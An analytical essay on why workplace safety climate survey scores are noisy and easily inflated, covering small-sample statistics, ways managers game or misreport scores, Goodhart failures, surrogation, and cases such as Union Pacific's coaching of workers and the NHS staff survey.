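Chance still affects a ward's score even when most of its staff reply. Statisticians have a correction for samples that include most of a population, and if 20 of 26 staff replied, it would cut the margin of error by about half. Elliott, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2006), in *Are Finite Population Corrections Appropriate When Profiling Institutions?*, argue against using it to judge small hospitals and nursing homes, because it misrepresents how reliable the results are. The same reasoning applies to a ward, because the hospital wants to know what the ward is like to work on, and the 26 people who happened to be on the rota that month are only a sample of those who might have been.

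The binomial calculation is still rough. It treats respondents as independent, but colleagues talk to each other and can all be affected by the same bad week, which makes scores less stable than the table suggests. But if the same 20 people with settled opinions reply every year, the score will change less than the table suggests. Employers with several years of data can measure the actual variation instead of using the formula.

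Researchers have done this for schools, which face the same problem when governments reward them for test results. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, studied elementary schools in North Carolina. Temporary factors accounted for more than 80% of the variation in how much average scores changed from one year to the next among the smallest fifth of schools, and over 60% among the largest fifth. Each year the state gave special recognition to the 25 schools with the largest gains. Over four years, the smallest tenth of schools were 23 times as likely as the largest tenth to receive it because their scores varied more, although their average gains were no better. An employer that gives prizes to its most improved wards should expect small wards to win most of them and to be the most common failures too.

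People readily find explanations for such changes. In 1999, Provincetown's scores improved more than those of any other school in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* described at length how the school had changed its teaching. Twenty-two pupils had taken the test, a number reported only in a detailed table of results.

Among the Norwegian units that Brubakk and colleagues followed, 39% of those below the 60% line in 2012 were above it two years later, while 24% of those above it had dropped below. A manager who looked only at the units that began below the line would have seen an impressive rate of improvement and missed the declines.

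### What repeated surveys change

Surveying more often can make luck more or less important, depending on the rule for passing. If each year's luck is independent, a ward with 20 replies and a true figure of 55% has about an 80% chance of reaching 60% at least once in three annual surveys, but only a 7% chance of reaching it all three times. A rule that rewards a ward the first time it passes will therefore reward most wards whose true figure is slightly below 60%. If a ward must pass every year, one with a true figure of 65% would more often than not fail at least once in three years, despite being above the target.

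Requiring scores to rise every year is harsher still. The proportion of North Carolina pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55% to 70% between 1994 and 1999, a gain Kane and Staiger call the envy of many other states. Yet only 11% of schools improved in all five years. Similarly, *Exploring patient safety culture and opportunities for improvement* (2025) reports that climate scores in a Dutch children's intensive care unit generally rose between 2009 and 2023, but with interruptions, particularly in 2017. If managers had been judged on that year's change alone, they would have appeared to be failing even though scores were rising over the longer period.

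Pooling results across years works better. If the 55% ward combines three years of replies, it has 60 instead of 20, and its chance of reaching 60% by luck drops from 41% to about 26%. Kane and Staiger found that an optimally weighted average of schools' past scores predicted more than twice as much of the variation in future performance as a single year's score did. A simple average usually achieved more than half of that gain. However, pooled scores are slower to reflect a real improvement, because the latest year counts for only a third of a three-year average.

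Three or more surveys also make it possible to test whether changes in scores are noise. If the changes are pure luck, an unusually high score raises the change before it and lowers the change after it, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. If the changes last and are independent of each other, the correlation is about zero. Kane and Staiger found a correlation of −0.37 for average mathematics scores, which implies that about 74% of the variation in the changes was temporary. Johns Hopkins surveyed the same 144 units three times and could have run this test, but Paine and colleagues do not report it.

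### Minimum sizes and margins

The formula behind the table also gives the minimum number of replies a unit needs. For a single score near 55%, a margin of plus or minus 10 points requires about 95 replies. To distinguish a 10-point rise from chance, the unit needs about 190 replies in each survey, and to have an 80% chance of recognising a real 10-point rise, it needs nearly 400 in each. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, points out that halving the change an employer wants to detect quadruples the number of replies needed. Few wards or crews are that large. A 10-point target makes sense for a whole hospital or a large plant, but in a ward of 26 people, meeting it would depend mostly on luck.

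Bird and colleagues recommend judging a unit by whether the interval around its result includes the target. With 20 replies and a 60% target, a ward is clearly below target if seven or fewer replies are positive, and clearly above it if 17 or more are. Anything from 8 to 16 is compatible with a true figure of 60%. With 100 replies, the uncertain range narrows to between 51 and 69. Many small wards will fall in the uncertain range every year. An employer who wants a firmer result needs more replies, and can get them by pooling several years or combining similar wards.

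A funnel plot, which shows each unit's score against its number of replies, makes the same rule easy to apply. The limits are wide for small units and narrow for large ones, and only scores outside them need explaining. In *Hospital league tables* (Bird), the chair of the working party recalls hearing that Tony Blair, then prime minister, called the limits "tram-lines" and accepted that ministers need not intervene in hospitals or prisons that stayed within them.

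Bird and colleagues also warn against raising the target to match each good result. If a ward with a true figure of 60% happens to score 70% one year, and 70% becomes its new minimum, it will probably fail the next year even if its work hasn't changed. They object as well to giving a small group the same target as a whole country. For a teacher to be 99% confident that at least 75% of a class of 30 will pass a test, the expected pass rate has to be close to 90%. Similarly, a head nurse with 20 respondents needs a true figure of about 75% to be 95% sure of reaching 60%, so she has a reason to look for extra points even when her ward is comfortably good enough.

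## How a score can rise while the work stays the same

A head nurse can add a few points to a ward's score at every stage of a survey, from choosing the questions to writing the final report. Few of the methods require anyone to lie, and some raise the score even when nobody intends to. But a score rises only if something changes between surveys. If staff overrate their ward by the same amount in two surveys, both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still right.

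### Before the survey opens

Rewording a statement can change its result considerably. In 2019 AHRQ's contractor tested a new version of the agency's hospital questionnaire in 25 hospitals. Staff received either the old or the new version at random, so any consistent difference in their answers came from the questionnaire. Sorra reports in *AHRQ Surveys on Patient Safety Culture Hospital Survey Version 2.0* that 70% responded positively to the old wording, "When one area in this unit gets really busy, others help out", and 86% to the new wording, "During busy times, staff in this unit help each other". This 16-point difference on one statement is larger than the 8.4 points that the average unit at Johns Hopkins gained on its whole safety climate score in two years.

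Adding a "does not apply or don't know" option raised scores by about two points, because analysts leave those answers out of the percentage. Suppose 60 people answer positively, 10 neutrally and 30 negatively, for a score of 60%. If the 10 neutral people choose "don't know" instead, the score becomes 60 out of 90, or 67%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Scores on an earlier draft with fewer negatively worded statements were so much higher than on the old questionnaire that the developers worried about acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. They put negatively worded statements back.

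Scores can rise this way without anyone intending it. The developers wanted a clearer questionnaire, and AHRQ tells hospitals that score differences between the two versions probably come from the questionnaire and not from the culture. But someone who wants a higher score can exploit the same effect. *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,570 employees of Shanghai Disney Resort, in which the share of positive answers to the statements about supervisors ranged from 72% to 94%. A firm could shorten such a questionnaire to save time, keep mostly the statements that get the most positive answers, and report a better score the next year.

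The choice of benchmark affects how good a score looks. The average positive score for whether supervisors seriously consider staff suggestions was 75% on AHRQ's old questionnaire and 80% on the new one. A hospital that scores 78% on the new version is below average, but will look above average if someone mistakenly compares it with the old figures. Even the right benchmark has limits, because hospitals choose whether to submit their results. AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* lists a 2024 report covering 445 American hospitals and more than 280,000 respondents, but AHRQ's *The SOPS Databases Submission System* warns that the participants are not nationally representative. A hospital could move up the rankings only because some better ones stopped taking part.

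Who is invited to take the survey can affect the score, because managers tend to answer more favourably. In *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, a study from Tanzania, managers and supervisors gave higher ratings than production workers on several themes, including how fairly management treats people after accidents. Suppose 20 nurses reply and ten are positive, so the ward scores 50%. If the hospital also invites five supervisors and all of them answer positively, the score rises to 60%. The hospital could be gaming the score or innocently trying to include everyone. The official guide to AHRQ's questionnaire, *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0* (Sorra, Yount and colleagues, 2019), allows hospitals to survey all types of staff, from housekeepers to administrators.

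A manager can also raise the score by opening the survey just after new equipment arrives, or by delaying it after a bad accident. The closing date matters too. Sorra and colleagues advise hospitals to keep a survey open for another week or two if too few people have replied. This is sensible as long as nobody making the decision can see the score. Take the ward from the previous section whose true figure is 55%. With 20 replies, it has a 41% chance of reaching 60% by luck. If the manager checks after ten replies, closes the survey if the score is at least 60%, and otherwise waits for all 20, the chance rises to 58%. She may believe she is closing it early because she has enough replies.

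### While staff are answering

At Shanghai Disney Resort, Lyu and colleagues gave the survey link to department managers, who passed it on to their staff. The managers had been instructed on privacy and voluntary participation, but the researchers thought the link had reached employees much like a task from the boss, and that some may have felt pressure to respond or doubted that the survey was anonymous. No statement drew more than about 6% disagreement. The resort may simply have had a good safety climate, and the study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that received the link from someone else. But if a firm had an outside contractor distribute the survey one year and its own managers the next, such pressure or doubts could raise its score, even if it made the switch only to save money.

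The AHRQ guide similarly allows hospitals that use paper forms to appoint a contact person in each unit to hand out the forms and remind staff to reply. These contacts are typically nurse managers, department managers or shift supervisors, so someone whose performance is judged by the score may be deciding which staff get a second reminder.

What managers tell staff before a survey can also affect the answers, even if what they say is true. In 2017 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, announced a 22-point rise in employee satisfaction. Government Executive's *Small Agency's Employees Say They Felt Pressured to Report Improved Job Satisfaction* (2017) described complaints from two employees. One said a senior adviser had told staff that Congress might abolish the agency if its survey results did not improve. The employee said the adviser never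 told them to give higher scores, but they took his remarks as a threat to their jobs. The agency's chair, Vanessa Sutherland, denied trying to influence the answers. She credited new staff, more frequent meetings and an internal newsletter, and pointed out that the scores had been extremely low and had begun to rise the year before.

Both explanations are plausible, and the numbers are consistent with either. About 38 of the agency's 43 employees replied, so the score could rise 22 points if only eight or nine people changed their answers. The adviser may not have meant to distort the survey and may only have passed on what he had heard. But an employee who gave a better rating to protect her job would have distorted it knowingly.

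A shared bonus gives staff a milder version of the same interest. Suppose everyone on a ward receives £200 if at least 60% of respondents are positive, and nine of the 16 are. One more would bring the ward to 63%. A nurse wavering between "neutral" and "agree" on a couple of statements can earn the bonus for the whole ward by choosing "agree", and she would hardly feel that she had lied.

Staff may also answer more favourably if they come to doubt that their answers are private. Sorra and colleagues distinguish anonymous surveys, in which nothing links an answer to a person, from confidential ones, in which the organisers can make the link but promise not to reveal it. A confidential survey lets the organisers send reminders only to people who have not replied, so a hospital might switch to one for convenience and unintentionally make its staff more cautious. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee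 in small units. Respondents to the AHRQ questionnaire are asked for their job, unit and length of service, which may be enough to identify someone on a ward of 26. The guide warns that some employees worry so much about being identified that they may cross out their hospital's identification number on a paper form.

### After the answers come in

Analysts make small decisions before calculating a score. If someone ticks two boxes on a paper form, Sorra and colleagues allow the hospital to count the more favourable answer or treat the item as missing, if it applies the same rule throughout. Changing the rule between surveys would change the score slightly. An analyst could do that by accident, or after trying both rules to see which gave the higher score.

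Merging units can have a much larger effect. Suppose 4 of 10 respondents are positive on one ward and 15 of 20 on the ward next door. Only the second ward meets a 60% target. If the hospital combines them, 19 of 30 respondents are positive, or 63%, and the hospital can report that all its units met the target. The guide recommends combining small groups to protect respondents' privacy, so a merger is not necessarily suspicious. It also tells hospitals not to report results for groups with fewer than five respondents. If a ward's staff are so disillusioned that only four reply, the hospital leaves that ward out of the results, and its average across wards may well rise.

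Finally, someone decides which results to report. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* found that only 9% of answers across 54 hospitals were "problematic", meaning they indicated a poor safety climate, but the figure was 65% for fear of blame and punishment. A hospital board that saw only the overall figure would be unlikely to know that most staff feared the consequences of making a mistake. An executive might omit the 65% figure to hide it, or because the board had asked for a one-page summary.

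Labels can mislead in the same way. The 95.6% that Lyu and colleagues call a "response rate" is the share of completed questionnaires they kept after removing unsuitable ones. It does not measure how many people who received the link replied.

### How a manager divides her effort

A simple model helps show when a bonus leads to safer work and when it only leads to a higher score. The score is S = C + M + N, where C is the true climate, M is the managed part and N is noise. A manager can raise C by dealing with hazards or M by influencing the answers. Her bonus depends only on S, so she earns the same for a one-point rise in either.

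*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer cannot measure all of them. Teachers who are paid for test results, for example, may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. The model also covers activities that improve a measure without helping the employer, such as manipulating accounts. In each case, the employee puts more effort into a task until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort.

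Suppose the head nurse cares about safety, so that each real point is worth 10 units to her even without a bonus. Real improvements get harder quickly, and each one costs her 4 units more than the last. Each managed point costs only 1 unit more than the last. If the bonus is r per point, she chooses x real points and y managed points so that:

- r + 10 = 4x + sy
- r = y + sx

The number s measures how much the two activities interfere with each other. They are independent when s is 0 and compete for her time when s is 1.5, since preparing staff for the survey uses time she could have given to hazards. If the second equation gives a negative y, y is set to 0 and she does no managing; x is treated the same way. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the result depends on s.

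| Bonus per point | Real points, independent tasks | Managed points, independent tasks | Real points, competing tasks | Managed points, competing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 5.75 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

When the tasks are independent, a larger bonus raises both the points earned through safer work and the points gained by managing the score. Most of the increase comes from managing the score because that takes less effort, so the employer gets some safer work but a badly inflated score.

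When the tasks compete, a small bonus leads only to real work, because the head nurse is already busy with it and managing the answers would get in the way. Once the bonus exceeds 6 units, managing becomes worthwhile and takes up time, so she does less real work. With a bonus of 13, she achieves less than with no bonus, but her score rises by 12 points instead of 2.5. An employer who looked only at the score would conclude that the biggest bonus worked best. In this model, once she has started managing, a larger bonus reduces her real work, provided that s, the rate at which managed points become harder to produce, is greater than 1.

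One activity can also make the other easier. A head nurse who tells staff what she has done about their complaints improves their opinion of the ward, and she may hear about more hazards as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measurable task makes more sense when doing that task also makes the unmeasured one easier.

They also describe conditions in which it is best to pay no bonus. In their example, a building contractor's customer can measure one part of the work, such as finishing on time, but not another essential part, such as attention to detail. If both draw on the same limited attention, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect the unmeasured part, so a fixed fee is better. This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus. That seems plausible for most head nurses, but an employer may not want to rely on it for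 every manager. Noise is another reason to keep a bonus small, because most people dislike having their pay depend on luck, and climate scores for small wards are very noisy.

### What managed points do to comparisons

Managed points also make it harder to tell which wards have the better climate. Suppose true climate has a variance of 100 across wards (a standard deviation of 10 points) and independent noise has a variance of 50. The correlation between the score and true climate is then 10/√150, or 0.82. If managers add managed points with a variance of 100, independent of both, the correlation falls to 10/√250, or 0.63, and the share of the variation in scores that reflects true climate drops from 67% to 40%. A ward that scored 15 points above average would then typically have a true climate 6 points above average, rather than 10.

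Comparisons between wards become less reliable when managers add different amounts to their scores. If every ward gained ten managed points, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. The distortion is worse if the weakest wards manage their scores the most, which is likely when they are the ones at risk of missing a target. With a correlation of −0.5 between the true climate and the managed part of the score, the correlation between score and climate falls to 0.41. The variance of the scores is then 150, the same as it was without any managing, so an analyst who checked only the spread would notice nothing unusual.

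The highest scores can be the least trustworthy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score can go with a worse result on the goal. A climate score cannot exceed 100%, so the mathematics does not apply exactly. But if most managers inflate their ward's score by a point or two and a few inflate it by 30, an award for the ten highest-scoring wards will go disproportionately to the wards of those few.

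### Four ways for the measure to fail

The four kinds of Goodhart failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish help to sort these routes by their cause.

| Kind | Why the score stops reflecting the climate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks good luck | Praising the ward with the best score this year |
| Extremal | Scores move beyond the range where they were informative | Pushing a ward from 90% towards 100% |
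| Causal | The employer changes something that affects the score but not the work | Rewording statements, merging wards, changing who sends the link |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims responds to the target | Inviting favourable colleagues, closing the survey early, warning staff about a lost bonus |

Regressional failure is regression to the mean, which affects every imperfect measure and probably explains much of the pattern at Johns Hopkins. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal failure with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for. Climate questionnaires may have a similar limit. Lyu and colleagues found that theirs distinguished poor views of safety from average ones better than it distinguished good from very good, so the last few points before 100% may mean very little.

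The line between causal and adversarial failure depends on who acts and why. Removing a confusing survey statement is a causal failure if head office does it, but an adversarial one if a plant manager has it removed because it lowers his bonus, though the effect on the score is the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call one adversarial form the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the money. An employer who rewards a high score likewise creates the motive to game it. Threatening to punish cheats may discourage adversarial behaviour, but it does nothing about the other three kinds of failure.

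Causal failure can also begin with a well-meant attempt to improve the climate. Suppose a hospital runs a publicity campaign about how much it values safety. Staff think better of the hospital and say so in the survey, but the equipment is still faulty and the night shifts are still understaffed. The campaign has raised the score by changing only the perceptions that normally connect it to the work.

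### Mistaking the score for safety

The manager behind such a campaign may sincerely think she has made the hospital safer. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. They suggest that people replace a hard question, such as how well a ward deals with danger, with an easier one, such as what the ward scored, without noticing.

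In surrogation, a manager mistakes the score for safety itself. This differs from gaming because she does not mean to improve the score at the expense of safety. In the model, the head nurse valued each real point at 10 units and got nothing from a managed point unless there was a bonus. If she mistakes the score for safety, a managed point is also worth 10 units to her. When the tasks compete, she will then add ten managed points and no real ones, even without a bonus. A head nurse who cared just as much about safety but understood the difference would add 2.5 real points and no managed ones.

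Bonuses appear to make surrogation more likely, but experiments have also found it when no bonus was offered, so abolishing the bonus may not prevent it. A rule against dishonesty would not prevent it either, since the manager could describe everything she had done openly. Her superiors may make the same mistake. If they take a rise from 61% to 69% as proof that the wards are safer, they may cut back on inspections, and the work could become more dangerous while the score continues to rise.

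## Evidence that rewards and penalties change the scores

No published study seems to have compared units rewarded for their climate scores with units that were not, so the evidence is indirect. Officials have documented a few cases of interference with safety assessments and staff surveys. Researchers have asked managers how they treat other safety measures that affect their bonuses, and have tested how people rate a boss when the rating matters. These findings are good reason to expect some distortion when pay depends on a climate score, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size. In the largest body of survey data, from England's National Health Service (NHS), scores stayed poor under considerable public scrutiny.

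### Coaching at Union Pacific

The clearest official finding of coaching concerns Union Pacific, an American railway. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator, began to assess the company's safety culture on 4 April 2024. It was examining all the largest railways after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and released hazardous chemicals. The FRA stopped collecting data at Union Pacific about three weeks after it began.

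*FRA halts safety culture assessment of Union Pacific, citing coaching of workers* (Lassen, 2024) quotes a letter from Karl Alexy, chief safety officer of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), explaining why the agency stopped the assessment. Alexy wrote that employees had been coached to give specific answers in FRA interviews. Some had been told to notify a supervisor if the agency approached them, and others were reluctant to talk because they feared retaliation. According to the letter, the reports of coaching came from across the company's network and from different occupations.

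In *Union Pacific undermined regulators' efforts to assess safety, US agency says*, Funk (2024) reports the company's more innocent explanation. A spokeswoman said the concerns centred on one manager, who had sent the FRA's questions to employees in his department to help them prepare. The company's president, Beth Whited, apologised for any confusion and said the steps "were intended to help, not hinder".

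One message could explain reports from many places, since the manager's department extended across the railway. It does not obviously explain the instruction to report contact with the FRA or the fear of retaliation. But Alexy wrote in the letter only that "numerous" employees received coaching, so outsiders cannot tell whether the practice involved dozens of people or thousands.

It is also uncertain whether anyone coached staff for a questionnaire, because Alexy's letter refers to interviews. A later letter from Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), refers to "surveys", and SMART Union's *Union Pacific corrupts FRA safety survey* says the FRA's assessments begin with an employee survey. Cantwell and the union may be using "survey" loosely to mean the same interviews.

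As far as the published accounts show, no bonus was involved, but the company had reason to care how it looked to a regulator and to Congress. According to Cantwell, its derailment rate was 30% higher than the next worst large railway's. The case is good evidence that people in an organisation will try to shape what staff tell an outside assessor. It doesn't show how much coaching changes a score, because the FRA stopped before it had a result.

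*Union Pacific railway interfered in federal safety audit, agency says*, in Lincoln Daily News, reports that the agency expected to start again later that year or early in 2025. Meanwhile, the company commissioned its own assessment. Union Pacific (2025) says it surveyed more than 27,000 employees with an outside firm, held 15 focus groups and met more than 65 union representatives. It announced changes, including to training and equipment ordering, but no scores. Jared Cassity, the safety chief of the largest rail union, had told Funk beforehand that he doubted an internal survey would be accurate because many workers were afraid to speak out.

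### Candid crews and a misleading report

The US armed forces survey units about their "command climate", which includes safety, leadership, discrimination and many other topics. A commander is in roughly the same position as a head nurse whose staff are assessing her. KPBS's *Fired San Diego Navy ship captain struck, bullied, screamed at crew* (2024) reports that a quarter of the crew of the cruiser USS Lake Erie answered the survey in autumn 2022, a few months after a new captain took command. They made 70 negative comments about her, mostly about her temper and yelling, and nine positive ones.

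According to a memo by the captain's superior, an admiral, she left out the negative comments when she briefed him on the results in January 2023. She wrote instead that the ship's climate was "healthy" and its leadership "supportive". The Navy removed her from command that October, after an investigation found that she had bullied officers and struck some of them.

Sailors who felt they had to "walk on eggshells" around their captain still wrote what they thought of her in the survey, and nobody reported that she had coached them. The distortion came afterwards, when the captain summarised the results of her own assessment for her superior. An employer that protects respondents' anonymity but lets managers present their own units' results leaves room for the same distortion.

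Crews on other ships have been just as blunt. Navy Times' *You all suck* (2020) recounts how climate surveys on the cruiser USS Shiloh revealed an exhausted and demoralised crew whose captain punished sailors with bread and water. Sailors worried about the ship's safety and whether it could shoot down a North Korean missile. Both cases suggest that staff do not always flatter a superior they fear.

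These surveys are a biased sample, though. Journalists learned about them because both captains came under investigation. A captain who successfully pressed the crew for good answers would have had a good survey and might never have attracted an investigator.

*How To Conduct a Command Climate Survey (2023)*, an unofficial copy of answers from a military training course, advises against basing major personnel decisions on the survey alone, partly because respondents may change their answers if they believe poor results would bring punishment. This warning comes from people who run such surveys, but it includes no data on how often respondents do this.

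### Why so little comes to light

Few other official findings of this kind seem to exist. This doesn't show that coaching is rare, because a climate survey leaves very little evidence for an investigator to find.

An injury usually leaves traces outside the safety department: an injured person, often a medical record, and in the United States an entry in a log that most larger employers must keep by law. An inspector can compare the log with the clinic's records, but has no second record for checking an opinion given in a safety climate survey. If a head nurse informally tells 20 nurses that a poor score will cost the ward money, and they all tick "agree", the data look the same as those from a contented ward. Anonymity makes the problem worse, because an investigator cannot ask respondents why they answered as they did.

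People who know about the pressure may also have reasons to keep quiet. Staff who share in a bonus would lose by reporting it. At the US Chemical Safety Board, where two employees did complain, it was their word against the chair's. Unlike most survey organisers, the FRA had inspectors who met employees face to face and could hear about the coaching directly.

Restrictions on who sees the results further reduce the chance of discovery. The Defense Equal Opportunity Management Institute's *DEOMI Organizational Climate Survey (DEOCS) Report* (2017) for one Army command is labeled "Commander/Director Eyes Only". This restriction makes sense if the survey is meant for private diagnosis, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a commander's account of the results is inaccurate.

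### What managers say about other safety bonuses

Interviews reveal some behaviour that official inquiries miss. For *Risky Rewards* (2015), the Australian sociologists Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen interviewed managers in hazardous industries about how their bonuses worked. They concluded that bonuses do influence what managers focus on, partly because people care about the recognition as well as the money. But the safety part of a bonus usually depended on injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion or other major accident, so managers could respond as the scheme intended and still neglect the most serious dangers.

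Oswald, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argue in *The use and abuse of safety indicators in construction* that safety indicators lose much of their value once firms use them to judge performance, because people start to manipulate the numbers.

Both works are mainly about counts, such as injuries, inspections or completed observation cards, so they do not establish that managers distort climate scores in the same way. One or two people can change a count. A supervisor can keep an injury out of the statistics by having a doctor treat it as first aid, and someone who is short of observation cards can fill in a few more without observing any work. A manager who wants to change a climate score needs other people to answer differently, and some of them may resent being asked.

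If managers will reclassify injuries to protect a bonus, there is no reason to think they would be more scrupulous about a survey, though they would probably need different methods. They may find survey scores harder to control than injury records, but they also run less risk, since telling staff that the survey matters to the ward breaks no rule.

### Experiments on rating the boss

Staff who complete a climate survey are partly rating their managers, so studies of such ratings offer the closest controlled evidence. In *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings*, Antonioni (1994) studied 38 managers and 183 of their subordinates. Subordinates who put their names to their ratings rated their managers significantly higher than those who answered anonymously.

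Antonioni varied who could be identified but did not offer anyone a reward. The result matters for climate scores because staff often doubt that surveys are anonymous, especially in small wards. A bonus could strengthen those doubts, since a nurse may reasonably expect a manager with money at stake to try harder to find out who gave the low marks.

A larger body of research compares ratings that affect pay or promotion with ratings for research or staff development. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies with a total sample of more than 57,000. Ratings that affected pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher.

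As a rough calculation, suppose individual scores on a ward follow a bell curve and 55% of staff are above the cut-off for a positive respondent, which puts the cut-off 0.13 standard deviations below the mean. If an effect of that size raised everyone's score by a third of a standard deviation, the cut-off would be 0.46 standard deviations below the new mean, and about 68% of staff would count as positive. The ward would gain 13 percentage points with no change in its work, which is enough to meet the Johns Hopkins goal by either route.

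A serious objection to applying the figure in this way is that Jawahar and Williams found a larger effect when practising managers rated real subordinates, whereas in a climate survey the subordinates do the rating. A manager who rates a subordinate generously avoids an awkward conversation and may win a good worker a pay rise. A nurse who rates her ward generously mainly helps her boss, and one with a grievance may rate it harshly. The 13 points therefore illustrate what would happen if the effect carried over in full, and a forecast for a real ward could be much lower or even negative.

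*A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose on the Quality of Multisource Ratings* (Greguras, Robie and colleagues, 2003) examined how much of the variation in ratings of managers reflected differences between the managers rather than between the raters. In ratings by subordinates, differences between the managers accounted for a smaller share of the variation when the ratings were used for administrative purposes than when they were used for development. The study found no such difference in ratings by peers.

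This is probably the most relevant experimental or field result for anyone thinking of paying managers by climate score. It suggests that the score can become less informative even if the average does not rise. Some staff rate the boss too generously to protect them, and others rate too harshly because of a grudge. These distortions may cancel out in the average while making it harder to tell a good manager from a poor one. An employer who introduced a bonus and checked only whether scores rose would miss this loss of information.

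### Experiments on surrogation

Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested whether pay makes people confuse a measure with the goal behind it. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants acted as managers who had to make decisions in line with a company's strategy. Those paid on a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to treat the measure as if it were the strategy. The tendency was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the same strategy, perhaps because several imperfect measures remind people that none of them is the strategy itself.

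In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy. A head nurse who had helped decide what her ward needed to improve might likewise be less inclined to treat the score as the goal itself.

These experiments isolate the effect of pay better than a study of a real workplace could. But the participants made business decisions over a short session, with nobody's safety at stake. A head nurse sees patients every day, which may keep her attention on the danger to them, though she also works under her target for years and reports on it to superiors who may see only the number. The experiments make surrogation over a climate score plausible, but they don't show how common it is in hospitals.

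The ten statements in a climate survey probably also do not count as the kind of multiple measures that helped in the experiment, because the manager's pay would depend on a single score.

### A hospital where harm fell as scores rose

Some rises in climate scores accompany better results for patients. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio began a large safety programme in 2009 that included many improvement projects and trained about 10,000 employees in error prevention. AHRQ PSNet's *Improved safety culture and teamwork climate* (2017) summarises a study of the programme by Berry, Davis and colleagues. Over four years, scores on the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire rose, while harm to patients, serious safety events and deaths (adjusted for how ill the patients were) fell significantly.

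The fall in deaths is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because staff can hardly conceal a death. Staff who want to please their managers can report fewer incidents as well as give better survey answers, so a fall in reported harm might have the same cause as a rise in the score. A hospital could still make its adjusted mortality look better by recording its patients as sicker than before, but that would be a separate kind of manipulation, and nothing suggests that it happened here.

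The results are consistent with a rise in scores that reflects real improvement. They do not show that the better climate caused the fall in deaths, because the hospital was changing its training and procedures at the same time and there was no comparison hospital. The new procedures alone might have reduced deaths, and staff might have given better answers because they could see the improvement.

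The summary does not mention any target or bonus for the climate score. If there was none, Nationwide shows that scores can rise together with safety when managers have little reason to inflate them, which few critics of targets would dispute. If managers did have a target, the case would be much stronger evidence that an employer can set one without ruining the measure. Anyone citing the hospital in support of a bonus scheme would first need to show that its managers had a target.

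### The NHS survey that stayed poor

England's NHS has surveyed its staff every year since 2003 and publishes the results for each of the trusts that run its hospitals, ambulances and community services. Four of the questions ask whether staff would speak up about a concern and whether they think anything would be done about it. These questions are similar to the statements in a safety climate survey. If public scrutiny alone inflated such answers, the answers to these four questions should have improved.

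The NHS (2026) briefing on the 2025 survey shows all four scores at their lowest level in five years. The score in the last row of the table, for a question about staff's immediate managers, rose.

| Percentage of staff who agree | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
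| My organisation would address a clinical concern | 59.5 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 55.5 |
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| My organisation would address any concern I raised | 49.8 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 47.6 |
| My immediate manager takes effective action to help me with problems | 64.7 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 |

Luck cannot explain changes of this size, since about 751,000 trust staff replied in 2025. A change in who replied is not a good explanation either. The response rate fell from 51% to 49%. Out of every 100 staff, roughly 31.5 said in 2024 that they felt safe to speak up and 19.5 did not. In 2025 the figures were about 29.5 and 19.5. The missing respondents could account for the whole fall in the share who felt safe only if practically all of them felt safe.

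The trusts had reasons to want better results. The Care Quality Commission uses the survey to help decide which trusts to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*. A national campaign also aimed to improve the answers. After a scandal over poor care at Mid Staffordshire, the NHS created a National Guardian in 2016 to encourage staff to speak up, and by 2023 more than 1,000 local guardians were working in health organisations. For several years the National Guardian's office published an index that let anyone compare trusts.

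The National Guardian's Office then dropped the index. In its *Fear and Futility* (2023), the guardian, Jayne Chidgey-Clark, says she prefers "benefits, rather than penalties", and lists the ten most improved trusts instead. Scores on the questions about clinical concerns fell by about three points in the 2022 survey, just after the index ended. The fall could mean that trusts had been pressing staff for favourable answers while the ranking lasted, but it is weak evidence of gaming because too much else changed at the same time. The office points to severe strain on the service, and the fall was largest in ambulance trusts, where staff were under particular pressure.

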